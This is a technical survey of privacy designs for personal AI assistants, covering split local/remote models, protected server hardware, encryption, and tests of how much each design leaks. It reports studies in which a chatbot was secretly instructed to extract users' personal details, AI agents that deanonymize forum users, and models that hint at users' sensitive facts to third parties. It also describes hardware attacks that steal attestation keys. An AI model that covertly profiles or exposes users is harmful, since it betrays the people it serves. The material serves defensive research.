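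The largest remote model in Salemi's tests had 32 billion parameters. Scores rose with the size of either the local or the remote model, but the leading hosted models are far stronger than any tested. A 3-billion-parameter editor might make a much stronger model's answers worse, for instance by replacing an unusual but excellent word with an obvious one. The remote models tested were far too small to show whether this happens.

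### Letting the local model write first

SpecSteer reverses the roles. The local model drafts with the records in its prompt, and the remote model checks the draft without them. An ordinary check would reject personal details. In Lv and colleagues' example, a draft names the restaurant Gino's, which the remote model finds improbable because nothing in its prompt mentions the place. SpecSteer therefore accepts a token with probability

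$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P_{\text{remote}}}{\lambda\, P_{\text{plain}}}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{plain}}$ is the probability that the local model gives the token when it *doesn't* have the records, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the check is. Suppose that both probabilities are 0.001 for "Gino's" and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The fraction is then 2, and the token passes. For a blunder that the small model finds plausible (0.05) and the large one doesn't (0.0001), the fraction is 0.004, so the system almost always rejects it. It then draws a replacement from the remote model's scores, shifted towards the words that the records made more likely for the local model.

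With a local model of 0.6 billion parameters and a remote model of 32 billion, SpecSteer scored 33.03 in ROUGE-1 on product reviews. The remote model alone scored 31.18, and the local model with the records scored 23.18. Lv and colleagues report that SpecSteer wrote 1.74 times as fast as the remote model alone at the setting of $\lambda$ that gave 33.03, and 2.36 times as fast at a looser setting with slightly lower scores. They did not test a remote model that had the records, so it isn't clear how much of the profile's benefit SpecSteer recovers.

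This is the weakest of the five designs for privacy. Lv and colleagues keep the records on the device and leave the protection of the drafted text to other methods. The system accepted 53% to 57% of the local model's tokens at the stricter setting and up to 86% at the looser one. Most of the text the provider handles therefore comes from a model that has just read the profile. If the woman asked for a covering letter, the provider would receive it phrase by phrase, along with any rejected drafts. SpecSteer also needs the remote model's probability for each drafted token, which an interface that returns only text doesn't supply.

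### Planning without the records

In Bae and colleagues' design, the remote model receives the question and returns three to five smaller questions to put to the user's records, together with a guide to reasoning about the results. The local model writes the answer, and the remote model never receives anything the device finds. The guide covers several cases because the remote model doesn't have the records that would show which one applies. If someone asks why she keeps having a fever, the remote model suggests looking up how often it comes and whether she has travelled, and explains what to suspect in each case. The device finds that the fever returns every two days and that she has recently been to Africa, and the local model concludes that it may be malaria. Bae and colleagues keep the records in an encrypted online database, but a phone that stores its own records can search them directly.

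For "Plan a week of dinners", the remote model would probably suggest looking up diet, allergies, medicines, the number of people eating and the budget. The search could then find the warfarin that a keyword search missed, because it would cover medicines even though the woman never mentioned them. The guide might mention blood thinners and leafy greens among a dozen other cases, and the provider would not learn which case was hers.

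Bae and colleagues tested the design on MediQ and on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long simulated conversations. The LoCoMo scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. The local model in this table has 1 billion parameters.

| Who plans and who answers | LoCoMo | MediQ |
|---|---|---|
| Local model answers without a plan | 64.6 | 32.1 |
| Local model plans and answers | 82.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o plans, local model answers | 87.7 | 59.7 |
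| GPT-4o answers without a plan, with the records | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o plans and answers, with the records | 92.6 | 67.3 |

On LoCoMo, the small model with GPT-4o's plan scored 87.7, compared with 80.6 for GPT-4o without a plan and 92.6 for GPT-4o with one. Bae and colleagues emphasise the small model's win over GPT-4o without a plan. Most of the small model's improvement on LoCoMo came from having any plan, even its own. In medicine, its own plans did not help, while GPT-4o's nearly doubled its score but still left it 22 points behind GPT-4o with the records. A larger local model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 59.5 with GPT-4o's plans and did not close the gap.

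Plans can also mislead the model that follows them. When Bae and colleagues looked into why GPT-4o did worse on MediQ with a plan than without one, they found that its plans often named the most likely answer before any patient facts were available. The answering model then followed the plan and ignored the records. Instructing the planner to list possible answers without choosing one raised GPT-4o's score from 67.3 to 77.0. In the woman's case, a plan that recommended plenty of spinach as healthy could lead the local model to overlook her warfarin record.

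The design works only if the question itself reveals nothing private, so it doesn't help if the woman mentions her warfarin when she asks for the menu.

### Planning with placeholders

An assistant that changes a flight or returns a parcel cannot plan every step in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last. PAAC handles such tasks by having the remote model plan from masked text. If the user asks how much of her bank balance will remain after rent, the remote model receives the placeholders BALANCE and RENT and plans a subtraction. The device inserts the real amounts and does the subtraction. The local model condenses the result into a short finding, which the device masks before sending it to the remote model. The task ends when both models signal that it is complete.

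The tests paired Qwen3-4B on the device with Gemini 3 Flash. In the table, "leaked" is the share of private details in the user's request that remained in the text sent to the provider. Strict masking covers names, dates and emails as well as looser categories such as products.

| Tasks | Local model alone, no masking | Remote model alone, no masking | Remote model, strict pattern-based masking | PAAC, strict masking |
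|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50 tasks) | 49.3% | 88.7% | 66.7%, leaked 49.9% | 64.0%, leaked 15.7% |
| Retail service (115 tasks) | 37.7% | 59.6% | 28.4%, leaked 51.5% | 58.5%, leaked 16.2% |
| General research tasks (20 tasks) | 5.0% | 48.3% | 23.3%, leaked 15.1% | 31.7%, leaked 20.0% |

On the airline and retail tasks, PAAC leaked about a third as much as software that masks fixed patterns, and on retail it also completed twice as many tasks. There were too few research tasks to conclude much. PAAC's accuracy on the retail tasks fell from 89.8% with no masking to 58.5% with the strictest masking, although the paper describes its accuracy as stable when the privacy policy tightens. The remote model alone scored 59.6%, so dividing the roles improved accuracy when nothing was masked.

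About one private detail in six still got through on the airline and retail tasks, because whatever the local model fails to notice goes out unchanged. The types of the placeholders also stay visible by design, so the provider would learn from "MEDICINE" in the woman's request that she takes something. And the remote model can't use what it knows about anything whose name the device has masked. PAAC's developers give the example of travel planning, where the remote model is of little use without search or map tools because it doesn't have the place names. Masking a drug's name causes the same problem when the remote model plans a menu. PAAC suits jobs in which the private details only need to reach the right form or tool.

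### Disguising the purpose

Masked text can still reveal what someone is trying to do. In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a health authority sharing scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even with every name and number hidden, a reader could infer a public-health emergency from the request. In their system, PriCon, the local model turns the task into a different problem with the same mathematical structure. The hospitals might become computing jobs sharing processors. If the kind of calculation is also private, the local model can recast the allocation as a search for the cheapest route through a network. The remote model solves the substitute problem, and the local model translates the method back using a key that never leaves the device. If the solution fails when the device runs it, the local model sends a follow-up request in the same disguised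 terms.

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks, including budgets, logic puzzles and programming. They asked the remote model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to guess the real setting and purpose from everything it had received. When names and numbers were removed, its first guess was right 93% to 99% of the time. Decoy questions reduced that rate to between 3% and 30%, and PriCon's full disguise reduced it to zero. Each task took about six or seven rounds of consultation and 2.3 to 2.5 million tokens, roughly four to five times as many as asking openly.

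Every method in the comparison, including asking openly, solved 100% of the tasks, so the results can't show whether the disguise makes solutions worse. They also don't show that a model small enough for a phone could produce these disguises, because the "local" models included GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

PriCon would suit part of the woman's menu planning. Her phone could ask the remote model for a way to choose seven delivery routes so that fuel use stays even and the total cost stays under a limit, then apply the method to a table of recipes, with vitamin K in place of fuel. But Wang and colleagues note that the approach is less suited to questions whose answers depend on the real subject, such as the effects of a particular medication. She couldn't use it to find out which cheeses contain vitamin K. Her phone could also choose seven recipes from a table with a few lines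 of ordinary code, without consulting any remote model.

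## Protected server hardware and encrypted computation

In every design described so far, the company that runs the remote model can read whatever reaches it. Two techniques aim to prevent that. *Confidential computing* runs the model on hardware built to stop the operator from seeing the data, and some phone assistants already use it. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for a large model.

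### Memory that the operator can't read

The operator of an ordinary server controls its operating system and can therefore read everything in its memory. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area that the operating system can't access. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe its three main properties. Isolation stops outside software from reading or changing the program inside. Protected memory means the processor encrypts the program's data and detects tampering. Remote attestation proves to someone elsewhere which program is running.

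The model works on ordinary text. If the woman planning her dinners sent records 1 to 5 to such a server, "warfarin" would be readable there while the model wrote her menu, but only inside the protected area. Her phone wouldn't have to disguise the drug, and the model could take it into account.

*Attestation* works through a signature that the server's hardware computes:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{Hash}(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

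The hash is a short fingerprint of the program, and changing a single line of code changes it. The nonce is a random number that the user's device generates for this request, so the server can't replay an old signature. The hardware protects the secret key $sk$, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. If the operator adds a line that saves every prompt, the fingerprint no longer matches the expected one, and the device sends nothing.

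A valid signature shows which program is running, but not that it is harmless. Someone outside the company also has to be able to examine the program and confirm that it keeps no prompts.

Protected hardware slows processing only slightly. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, the slowdown was below about 7% for typical requests to a language model and close to zero for long requests to large models. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics processor.

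### What an iPhone checks before it sends a prompt

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that Apple built for requests too demanding for the phone. The phone goes through these steps:

1. It puts together the request, which contains the prompt, the choice of model and some settings.
2. It asks Apple's load balancer, the machine that distributes work, for servers. The load balancer has no information that identifies the user and returns a small group of servers that are probably free.
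3. It checks each server's certificate, which the server gets only after an inspection of its hardware.
4. It compares the fingerprint of each server's software with a public log that Apple can add to but can't secretly edit.
5. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed both checks can decrypt it.
6. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without linking it to a person.

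The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, the tool engineers normally use to log in to a machine. In an ordinary data centre, an engineer fixing an outage might copy prompts by accident. The servers delete each request after answering it, and they pick new storage encryption keys at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

Step 2 protects against an attacker who has broken into a few servers and wants one person's data. Suppose there are 1,000 servers, the phone encrypts each request for 10 of them, and the attacker controls one. The attacker can decrypt at most 1% of requests and can't steer the woman's requests to that server. If she asks for a menu every week, the attacker still has up to a 41% chance of being able to read at least one of her 52 requests in a year. That request would not carry her name, but "vegetarian, on warfarin, in Leeds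 with two children" might be enough for someone who knows her to identify her, so it is still worth leaving Leeds out of record 3.

Apple publishes the software of every production version, some of the security-critical source code, and tools for running a test server on a Mac. It also pays researchers who find flaws. Apple can publish the software up to 90 days after a version enters the log, so a harmful version could handle prompts for weeks before outsiders had looked at it. The log would prevent Apple from hiding the evidence afterwards.

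### How Google's system differs

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for requests that need its larger Gemini models. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that only the user can access the data, that administrators have no way in, and that the system discards the data when the session ends. The ordinary processors are AMD chips with a trusted execution environment. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, on a "hardened" platform that Google describes as comparable to a trusted execution environment.

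The phone sets up an encrypted connection to a first server, which connects to the others. Each server checks the next one's credentials, so the phone relies on checks that it doesn't make itself. Google's internal service compares each server with its own reference values and gives a secret key to those that pass. The phone communicates only with servers that can prove they have this key.

| | Apple's own data centres | Apple's system on Google Cloud (as announced in June 2026) | Google's Private AI Compute (November 2025) |
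|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips | Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors, Google's Titan security chip | AMD processors, Google's TPUs, Titan |
| What the phone relies on | The server's software matches the public log | The server runs software that Apple has approved | The server has a key that Google issues after its own check |
| What outsiders can examine | Full software images and some source code | Full software images and live test servers | Fingerprints of the software, and a summary of an outside audit |
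| How it hides who is asking | Relay run by another company, single-use credential | Apple states the same requirement | Relay run by another company, anonymous token |

Apple's phones can therefore refuse a server whose software is not in the public log, while a Pixel user depends on Google's internal check. Google's published fingerprints show whether a program has changed, but not what it does. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and had access to more than the fingerprints. In the same document, Google promised that later versions would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software.

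### Which assistants use protected servers in late 2026

In June 2026, Apple moved some of the work to another company's data centres for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company's most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use, now run on Google Cloud. Apple still controls the software. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer, so early users did not have the full set.

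The new Siri is the main personal feature built on this. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on a custom Gemini model and Nvidia processors, and that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says Apple never stores the data. *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Siri in iOS 27 can draw on messages, emails and other personal information. Most people's messages contain far more than the woman's eight records. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that a notice in iOS 26 and 27 asks for permission before data goes to Google's servers.

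TechInformed lists two early uses of Google's Private AI Compute on Pixel phones: Magic Cue, which makes timely suggestions, and summaries of voice recordings in more languages. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a lasting memory inside the protected system, available across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as planned. The memory would let Private AI Compute store a user profile as well as process prompts. It would also weaken one of the original system's protections, which was that an attacker who got in would find no past data.

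Other companies can rent similar protection. Google Cloud offers developers software that lets an app check a protected server and then encrypt prompts so that only that server can decrypt them. If the developer of the woman's meal-planning app used it, her prompts could pass through the developer's own relay server without the developer reading them. She would still have to trust the app, because it handles the records before encrypting them and could send a copy elsewhere. Sun and Guzzo (2026), at TikTok, presented a comparable design called Private Verifiable Compute in *Private AI*.

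### The chip maker, the code and the building

Someone who uses a protected server has to trust the company that made the chip, because that company's keys are used to certify the hardware. Duddu and He's security analysis assumes this trust. Days after Apple's first announcement in 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits praised the design in *PCC* (2024) but warned that users get only limited guarantees, since "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". For the servers in its own data centres, Apple makes the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and writes the code that the phone uses to check them. But iPhone owners already trust Apple with everything on their phones, so this objection matters most to people who fear that someone could force Apple to cooperate.

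The operator and the chip maker can be different companies. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's new confidential TPU, the 8tx, relies on AMD processors, although Google makes its own. TechRadar suggests that Google's audited software probably runs only on the type of chip that AMD and Intel make. Because of this reliance on AMD, Google doesn't vouch for all of its own hardware.

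The code can also fail without any attack on the chip. A bug might write part of a prompt to a log, and publishing the program helps only if somebody competent reads it. Duddu and He add that a model inside a protected environment can still reveal its input through its output. They studied several parties sharing one model, whereas the woman would receive her own menu. Web searches would still disclose her details, because the query leaves the protected server.

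Physical attacks are more serious for this kind of hardware. In 2025, several academic teams showed they could place a small, cheap circuit board between a server's processor and its memory and record the encrypted traffic. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can recognise repeats and work out secrets from them. Some of the attacks recovered attestation keys, which let an attacker run software that saves every prompt while signing the fingerprint of the expected software. A device that checks only the signature will accept it. *Side-channel* attacks infer secrets from traces such as timing or the pattern of memory use, and may not require opening the machine.

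Intel and AMD generally exclude attacks that involve tampering with the machine from what these features protect against. AMD's technology includes defences against side channels, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025). Google also points to the physical security of its data centres, which is good protection against outside thieves but does little for a user who wants to keep out Google itself, because Google controls the building.

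Apple's reply is more specific: it says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, but also publishes the surrounding software and denies everyone privileged access to it. Apple keeps a permanent list of all the Google Cloud hardware in its system, so a key stolen from a processor bought elsewhere should not be enough for an attack. For parts that could leak user data, two chips from independent vendors must both confirm the software, so an attacker would have to defeat both. Trail of Bits also counts the random choice of servers as a defence against hardware leaks. These measures make an attack on a particular user expensive, and few attackers would spend that much to learn someone's dinner plans. Court orders, curious staff and careless logging are more likely dangers for the user, and protected servers reduce all of them.

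### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip, because the server never has the key. A toy version shows the principle. The woman's phone picks a secret key $p$ = 10,007 and encrypts a small number $m$ as

$$c = p\,q + 100\,r + m$$

where $q$ and $r$ are random. To decrypt, the phone divides by $p$, takes the remainder and keeps its last two digits. Suppose she ate 6 portions of greens last week and 7 this week. With $q = 5$ and $r = 2$, the 6 becomes 50,241. With $q = 3$ and $r = 1$, the 7 becomes 30,128. The server adds them and returns 80,369. Dividing by 10,007 leaves 313, whose last two digits are 13, the correct total. The server has added two numbers without learning either.

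Multiplication is harder. The server's product is 1,513,660,848, which the phone decrypts to 28 instead of 42. The random part $100r$, called *noise*, hides the message, but it grows with each calculation, and here it has become too large for the key. With a key of 100,003, the same steps give 42, though this toy example is far too simple to be secure. Larger keys mean larger numbers and slower arithmetic. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, as well as other operations that are poorly suited to this kind of encryption.

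Salemi reports that the technique often slows computation by a factor of more than 1,000 and that no major provider offers it. Duddu and He report that cryptographic methods in general take hundreds of seconds per token, including those in which several computers share a calculation so that none has all the data. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 400-token menu would take 11 hours. Google presented HEIR, an open-source compiler for private AI programs, in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026). Such tools should spare developers much of the specialist work, but they don't make a large model run fast under encryption.

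Searching takes much less computation than writing, because ranking records by embeddings needs only one dot product per record. Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues (2026) built a two-round search in *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval Against Malicious Service Providers*. The user's device sends an encrypted query vector, and the server multiplies it by the vectors of all its documents and returns encrypted scores. The device decrypts the scores and picks the best document. It then sends an encrypted list with a 1 in that document's position and a 0 in every other, and the server multiplies this list by the documents' contents. The result is the chosen text, still encrypted, and the server can't tell which document it came from. The server also has to prove that it used the documents it had committed to, so it can't substitute a false passage.

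A search through a collection the size of a clinical reference work took one to three minutes of server time. Searching the medical literature that such a work draws on would take hours. To reach these speeds, Tremblay Thibault and colleagues rounded each number in the vectors to 3 bits. With this rounding, one encoder kept 97% of its ranking quality on one medical test set and 99% on another.

If the woman's phone can't store the reference work, this could let the phone look up the vitamin K in a cheese without the company that owns the work learning what it looked up. A wait of a minute or more is tolerable if the phone plans the menu overnight.

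### Encrypting the stored profile

Some systems advertise an encrypted profile, which is a different protection from encrypted computation. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system that stores the user's records and their vectors only in encrypted form. The records form a chain in which each one contains the key to the next. When the user asks a question, her device proves her identity and the server recovers the first key. The server then decrypts the whole chain, searches it and passes the best matches to the model as unencrypted text.

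For the woman's menu, this system would decrypt all eight records to find the five it needs. On ordinary servers, the provider could therefore read more than if her phone searched the profile itself. The security proof covers an attacker who can see only stored data, and it assumes that protected hardware keeps the keys safe during use. *Privacy-Aware RAG* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) uses the same kind of encryption mainly to stop users from accessing each other's records.

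Encrypted storage is still useful against a stolen disk or a leaked backup. But if a system decrypts records on a server, its developer should ask where the decryption happens and who holds the key.

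## Testing how much an arrangement reveals

A fully local assistant sends the provider nothing, but most other arrangements send some text that depends on the user's records. How much this text reveals is hard to judge by reading it, so researchers give a language model, the *attacker*, whatever the provider would receive and have it guess facts about the user.

### The procedure

A developer can run such a test in five steps:

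1. List everything the provider receives over the whole exchange. For P³, in which the phone edits a remote model's draft, this means the question, the edited answer and the words that the phone replaced.
2. Choose the attacker. It should be as capable as the provider's own models, so the developer has to repeat the test when stronger ones come out.
3. Give the attacker only the user's question and record how often it guesses right. This measures the query-only baseline.
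4. Give the attacker everything on the list, for the same questions, and subtract the baseline. The difference is what the arrangement adds.
5. Report the uncertainty, and also the quality of the answers, because an assistant that never answers reveals nothing.

In their test of PriCon, Wang and colleagues followed the first step strictly and gave the attacker the whole exchange. Testing only the opening request would have missed anything revealed later.

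An attacker can also guess correctly by luck, or because of something else in the profile. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by repeating every run without the sensitive records and subtracting the result. For the woman planning her dinners, a developer could copy her profile without record 2 and plan 100 menus from each version. If the attacker guesses "blood thinner" for 30 menus from the full profile and 4 from the copy, the warfarin record accounts for 26 of the 30. One user is not enough, so the developer would repeat this with many invented profiles and other medicines.

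### What models can infer from text

The method comes from Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand with up to eight attributes, such as age, income and location. GPT-4 then guessed these attributes from each person's comments. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three matched 95.2% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. For instance, it placed one writer in Melbourne because they complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre the city is known for.

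People assigned the labels by reading the comments, so 85.5% measures agreement with human profilers rather than true accuracy. The attack still worked after a commercial tool had deleted place names, dates and similar details, though GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%.

Newer attacks are more elaborate but not clearly better. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks, all using GPT-4o. On invented profiles with the same eight attributes, the original attack, which puts a person's whole history into one prompt, succeeded 88.7% of the time, and the other two 88.3% and 86.7%. When guessing age and sex from the real Reddit histories of 208 people, the original attack scored 92.1% and the others 84.6% and 57.0%. An attacker therefore needs little more than the text and a capable model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models probably do at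 least as well.

Khan and colleagues' system is useful for defence because it traces each guess to particular posts. In the Reddit histories, those posts were typically about 3% of what the person had written. A model given only those posts guessed right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. Withholding a few records can therefore remove much of the evidence, if the device can tell which ones to withhold.

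The closest evidence comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), which uses messages to an assistant rather than Reddit comments. The study used the ChatGPT histories of the same 1,057 people as Zaman and Hoque's health audit and removed every message in which a model detected users describing themselves by age, gender, religion or similar attributes. Llama-3.3-70B then inferred personal attributes from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

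Country was easy to infer partly because Brazilians write in Portuguese. When the model guessed country or gender correctly, it usually needed only the first 5% of a person's messages, or about 21 prompts for someone with this group's median of 427. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It guessed that half of the women were men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A provider that relied on such guesses would have accurate profiles of some customers and false ones of others.

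These attackers only read, but a provider also runs the chatbot, so it could steer the conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a GPT-4 chatbot secretly instructed to find out where a user lived and the user's age and sex. The chatbot was right 59.2% of the time against simulated users instructed not to reveal these details.

### The two tests of P³

Salemi ran two attacks on P³, each with 200 questions from LaMP-QA. The first tested *linkability*, or how well an observer can tell which of several people a text belongs to. The attacker received a question, its answer and five user profiles, and had to pick the profile of the person who had asked. The second tested *attribute inference*. The attacker received a question and its answer, and had to choose among five possible values for one fact about the user, such as occupation, religion or nationality.

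| What the provider receives | Right profile out of five | Right attribute out of five options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 20% | 20% |
| Question only | 22.5% | 55% |
| Question and P³'s edited answer | 24% | 58.5% |
| Question and the user's records | – | 100% |

The question alone raised the attacker's success at inferring user attributes from 20% to 55%, and P³ added another 3.5 points. Someone who asks how to prepare for a first Ramadan away from home reveals her religion, however the software handles her profile.

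But the 55% may be a little high, because the same model, which the paper calls GPT-4.2, picked the fact to test, wrote the wrong options and then guessed. People checked the options, but a model might still recognise the real one among alternatives it had invented. A run with the options and no question would have measured this. The 100% for the full records means little, because the researchers had taken the correct answers from those records.

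The linkability baseline, by contrast, is deliberately low, because Salemi drew the four rival profiles for each question from the 20 that most resembled the true one. When the rivals were random, the attacker found the right person nearly 100% of the time from the question alone. Salemi considers random rivals unrealistic, but the right choice depends on whom the provider has to tell apart. For example, a request for vegetarian dinners is easier to trace among five random customers than among five vegetarians with children.

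P³'s increases are too small to tell from chance. The 1.5-point increase on linkability is 3 questions out of 200, and the 3.5-point increase on attributes is 7. The true increase could be zero, or as much as about 10 points for linkability and 13 for attributes. The tests are therefore good evidence that P³ reveals far less than sending the records, but they can't confirm that it adds only the "marginal" leakage Salemi reports.

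A more sensitive analysis would compare the two conditions question by question. The exact McNemar test does this by counting only the questions on which the attacker's result changed. If the three extra successes on linkability were the only changes, chance alone would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time. The seven extra successes on attributes would pass the usual 5% threshold only if at most one other question had changed in the opposite direction, but Salemi reports only the totals. Without pairing, reliably detecting a rise from 22.5% to 24% would take about 12,000 questions per condition, and LaMP-QA's test sets contain 2,830.

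The attacker also had less information than a real provider would. Its prompt contained the question and the finished answer, but the provider would also have the words that the phone replaced.

Linkability isn't the main danger for most people, because a provider whose customers log in doesn't need an attack to learn who asked a question. Linkability matters where something separates the request from the person, such as the relay in front of Apple's protected servers or a meal-planning app that sends all its users' questions from one developer account.

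### Adding up many questions

Both tests cover one question at a time, but the woman might ask several a day for years. A toy model shows how weak evidence from many questions adds up. Suppose the provider knows that a series of questions comes from one of five people, and that for each question the attacker names the right person with probability $p$ and each of the other four with probability $q = (1-p)/4$.

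Take one of the four rivals. Each time the attacker names the true person, the logarithm of the odds against this rival rises by $\ln(p/q)$. Each time it names the rival, the logarithm falls by the same amount, and if it names anyone else, nothing changes. The average gain per question is therefore

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} - q \ln\frac{p}{q} = (p - q)\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

At the question-only rate of 22.5%, $q$ is 0.194 and the average gain per question is 0.0047. To reach odds of 20 to 1 against one rival, the attacker needs a total gain of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, which takes about 640 questions. At P³'s 24%, the average gain is 0.0117 and the attacker needs about 260 questions. The extra 1.5 points therefore cuts the number of questions by more than half. To reach odds of 20 to 1 against all four rivals together, the attacker would need about 940 questions at 22.5% or 375 at 24%.

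A heavy user could reach any of these totals. The median participant in Zaman and Hoque's audit had sent 427 prompts across only 75 conversations, and prompts in the same conversation tend to repeat the same clues.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the questions are independent. Fifty requests for vegetarian dinners provide hardly more evidence than one, so the real number of questions needed may be much higher. But an attacker who reads all the questions together can combine clues, such as Leeds in one and a divorce in another, and identify the person sooner. The model also assumes that the attacker confuses the true person with each rival equally often. In practice, some rivals resemble the true person more than others do, and an attacker who relies on a stereotype may become surer of the wrong person with every question.

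Because of sampling noise, the measured 22.5% could also reflect a true rate of 20%, in which case the attacker would never learn anything, or 28%, in which case it would need only about 70 questions. The figures of 640 and 260 therefore illustrate how fast evidence can grow, but they don't predict how long a given user stays anonymous.

For attributes, the same formula gives much smaller numbers. An attacker who guesses correctly 55% of the time from the question alone would need between four and five independent questions to favour the right option over a given wrong one by 20 to 1. The real number is surely higher, because the 55% is an average over facts that some questions make obvious and others don't touch. Still, the estimate suggests that a user's occupation or religion may become clear long before their identity does.

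An attacker who can search the web doesn't need a list of five candidates to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers and gave summaries of their posts to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them, for $1 to $4 per profile. Of the names it gave, 90% were right (confidence interval 86% to 93%). Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who hide their identity.

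Their other experiment comes closer to an assistant's logs. They used interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists about their work, which Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists, each from a single interview, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. Scientists publish papers that an agent can find. The woman's dinners have no similar public record, but her job hunt might if she has a professional profile online.

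### When an assistant tells the wrong person

Third parties, as well as the provider, may learn too much about the user. Assistants increasingly write emails, book tables and fill in forms, and any record in the prompt can end up in what they send. Running everything on the phone doesn't prevent this, because the local model can still read the whole profile.

Researchers test for it using *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that judges a disclosure by whether it fits the setting. The warfarin belongs in a message to the woman's dentist but not in one to her landlord. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten users with an average of 147 facts each and had models write messages to recipients such as doctors, employers and loan officers. They then checked whether a model ever disclosed a fact in a message that should have left it out. GPT-5 did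 so for 25.1% of the facts that at least one message should have left out, Claude Sonnet 4 for 44.4% and Qwen3-32B for 69.1%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the facts that the messages needed.

The rate depends heavily on how much someone uses the assistant. GPT-5 inappropriately disclosed 0.1% of the facts with one task and 9.6% with 40. Running each prompt five times raised the rate to 25.1%. Part of the rise comes from the measure, which counts a fact as disclosed once any message reveals it inappropriately, but a real disclosure can't be undone either. GPT-5 also labelled which disclosures were appropriate, which may have favoured it over the other models.

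By October 2026, newer models rarely stated a secret if told to be careful, but they still hinted at it. Huang and colleagues gave five models the memories of invented users, plus three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, Judaism or debt. The models answered routine messages about hotels, flights and meals that didn't require the fact. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the writer. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies stated the fact or let the guesser work it out. The control run has already been subtracted in the guessing columns.

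| Model | Stated, ordinary instructions | Guessed, ordinary instructions | Stated, told not to overshare | Guessed, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

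The models revealed the facts through helpful requests, such as asking for a fridge for medication, a low-salt meal or a return before sundown on Friday. A test that searched the replies for the word "diabetes" would have given GPT-6.1 Sol a perfect score. The instruction not to overshare barely reduced usefulness, since every model still met the users' stated needs in over 90% of cases, so a developer should include it.

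Huang and colleagues found that removing the name of the condition from the records hardly helped when the surrounding details remained. For GPT-6.1 Sol under the careful instructions, the guesser's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases without the name and 21.0% with it. The mention of vitamin K in the woman's record 2 could likewise reveal her condition without naming it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask the user before it sends a revealing request.

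In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 cases in which no single chat revealed a sensitive fact but several together did. One chat might contain the date of an appointment, another a booking code, and a third the information that the code belongs to a counselling programme. When the prompt included the full history, a 9-billion-parameter model stated the combined fact in 22.9% of cases while doing an unrelated task. When the prompt included at most five retrieved items, the model did so in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system.

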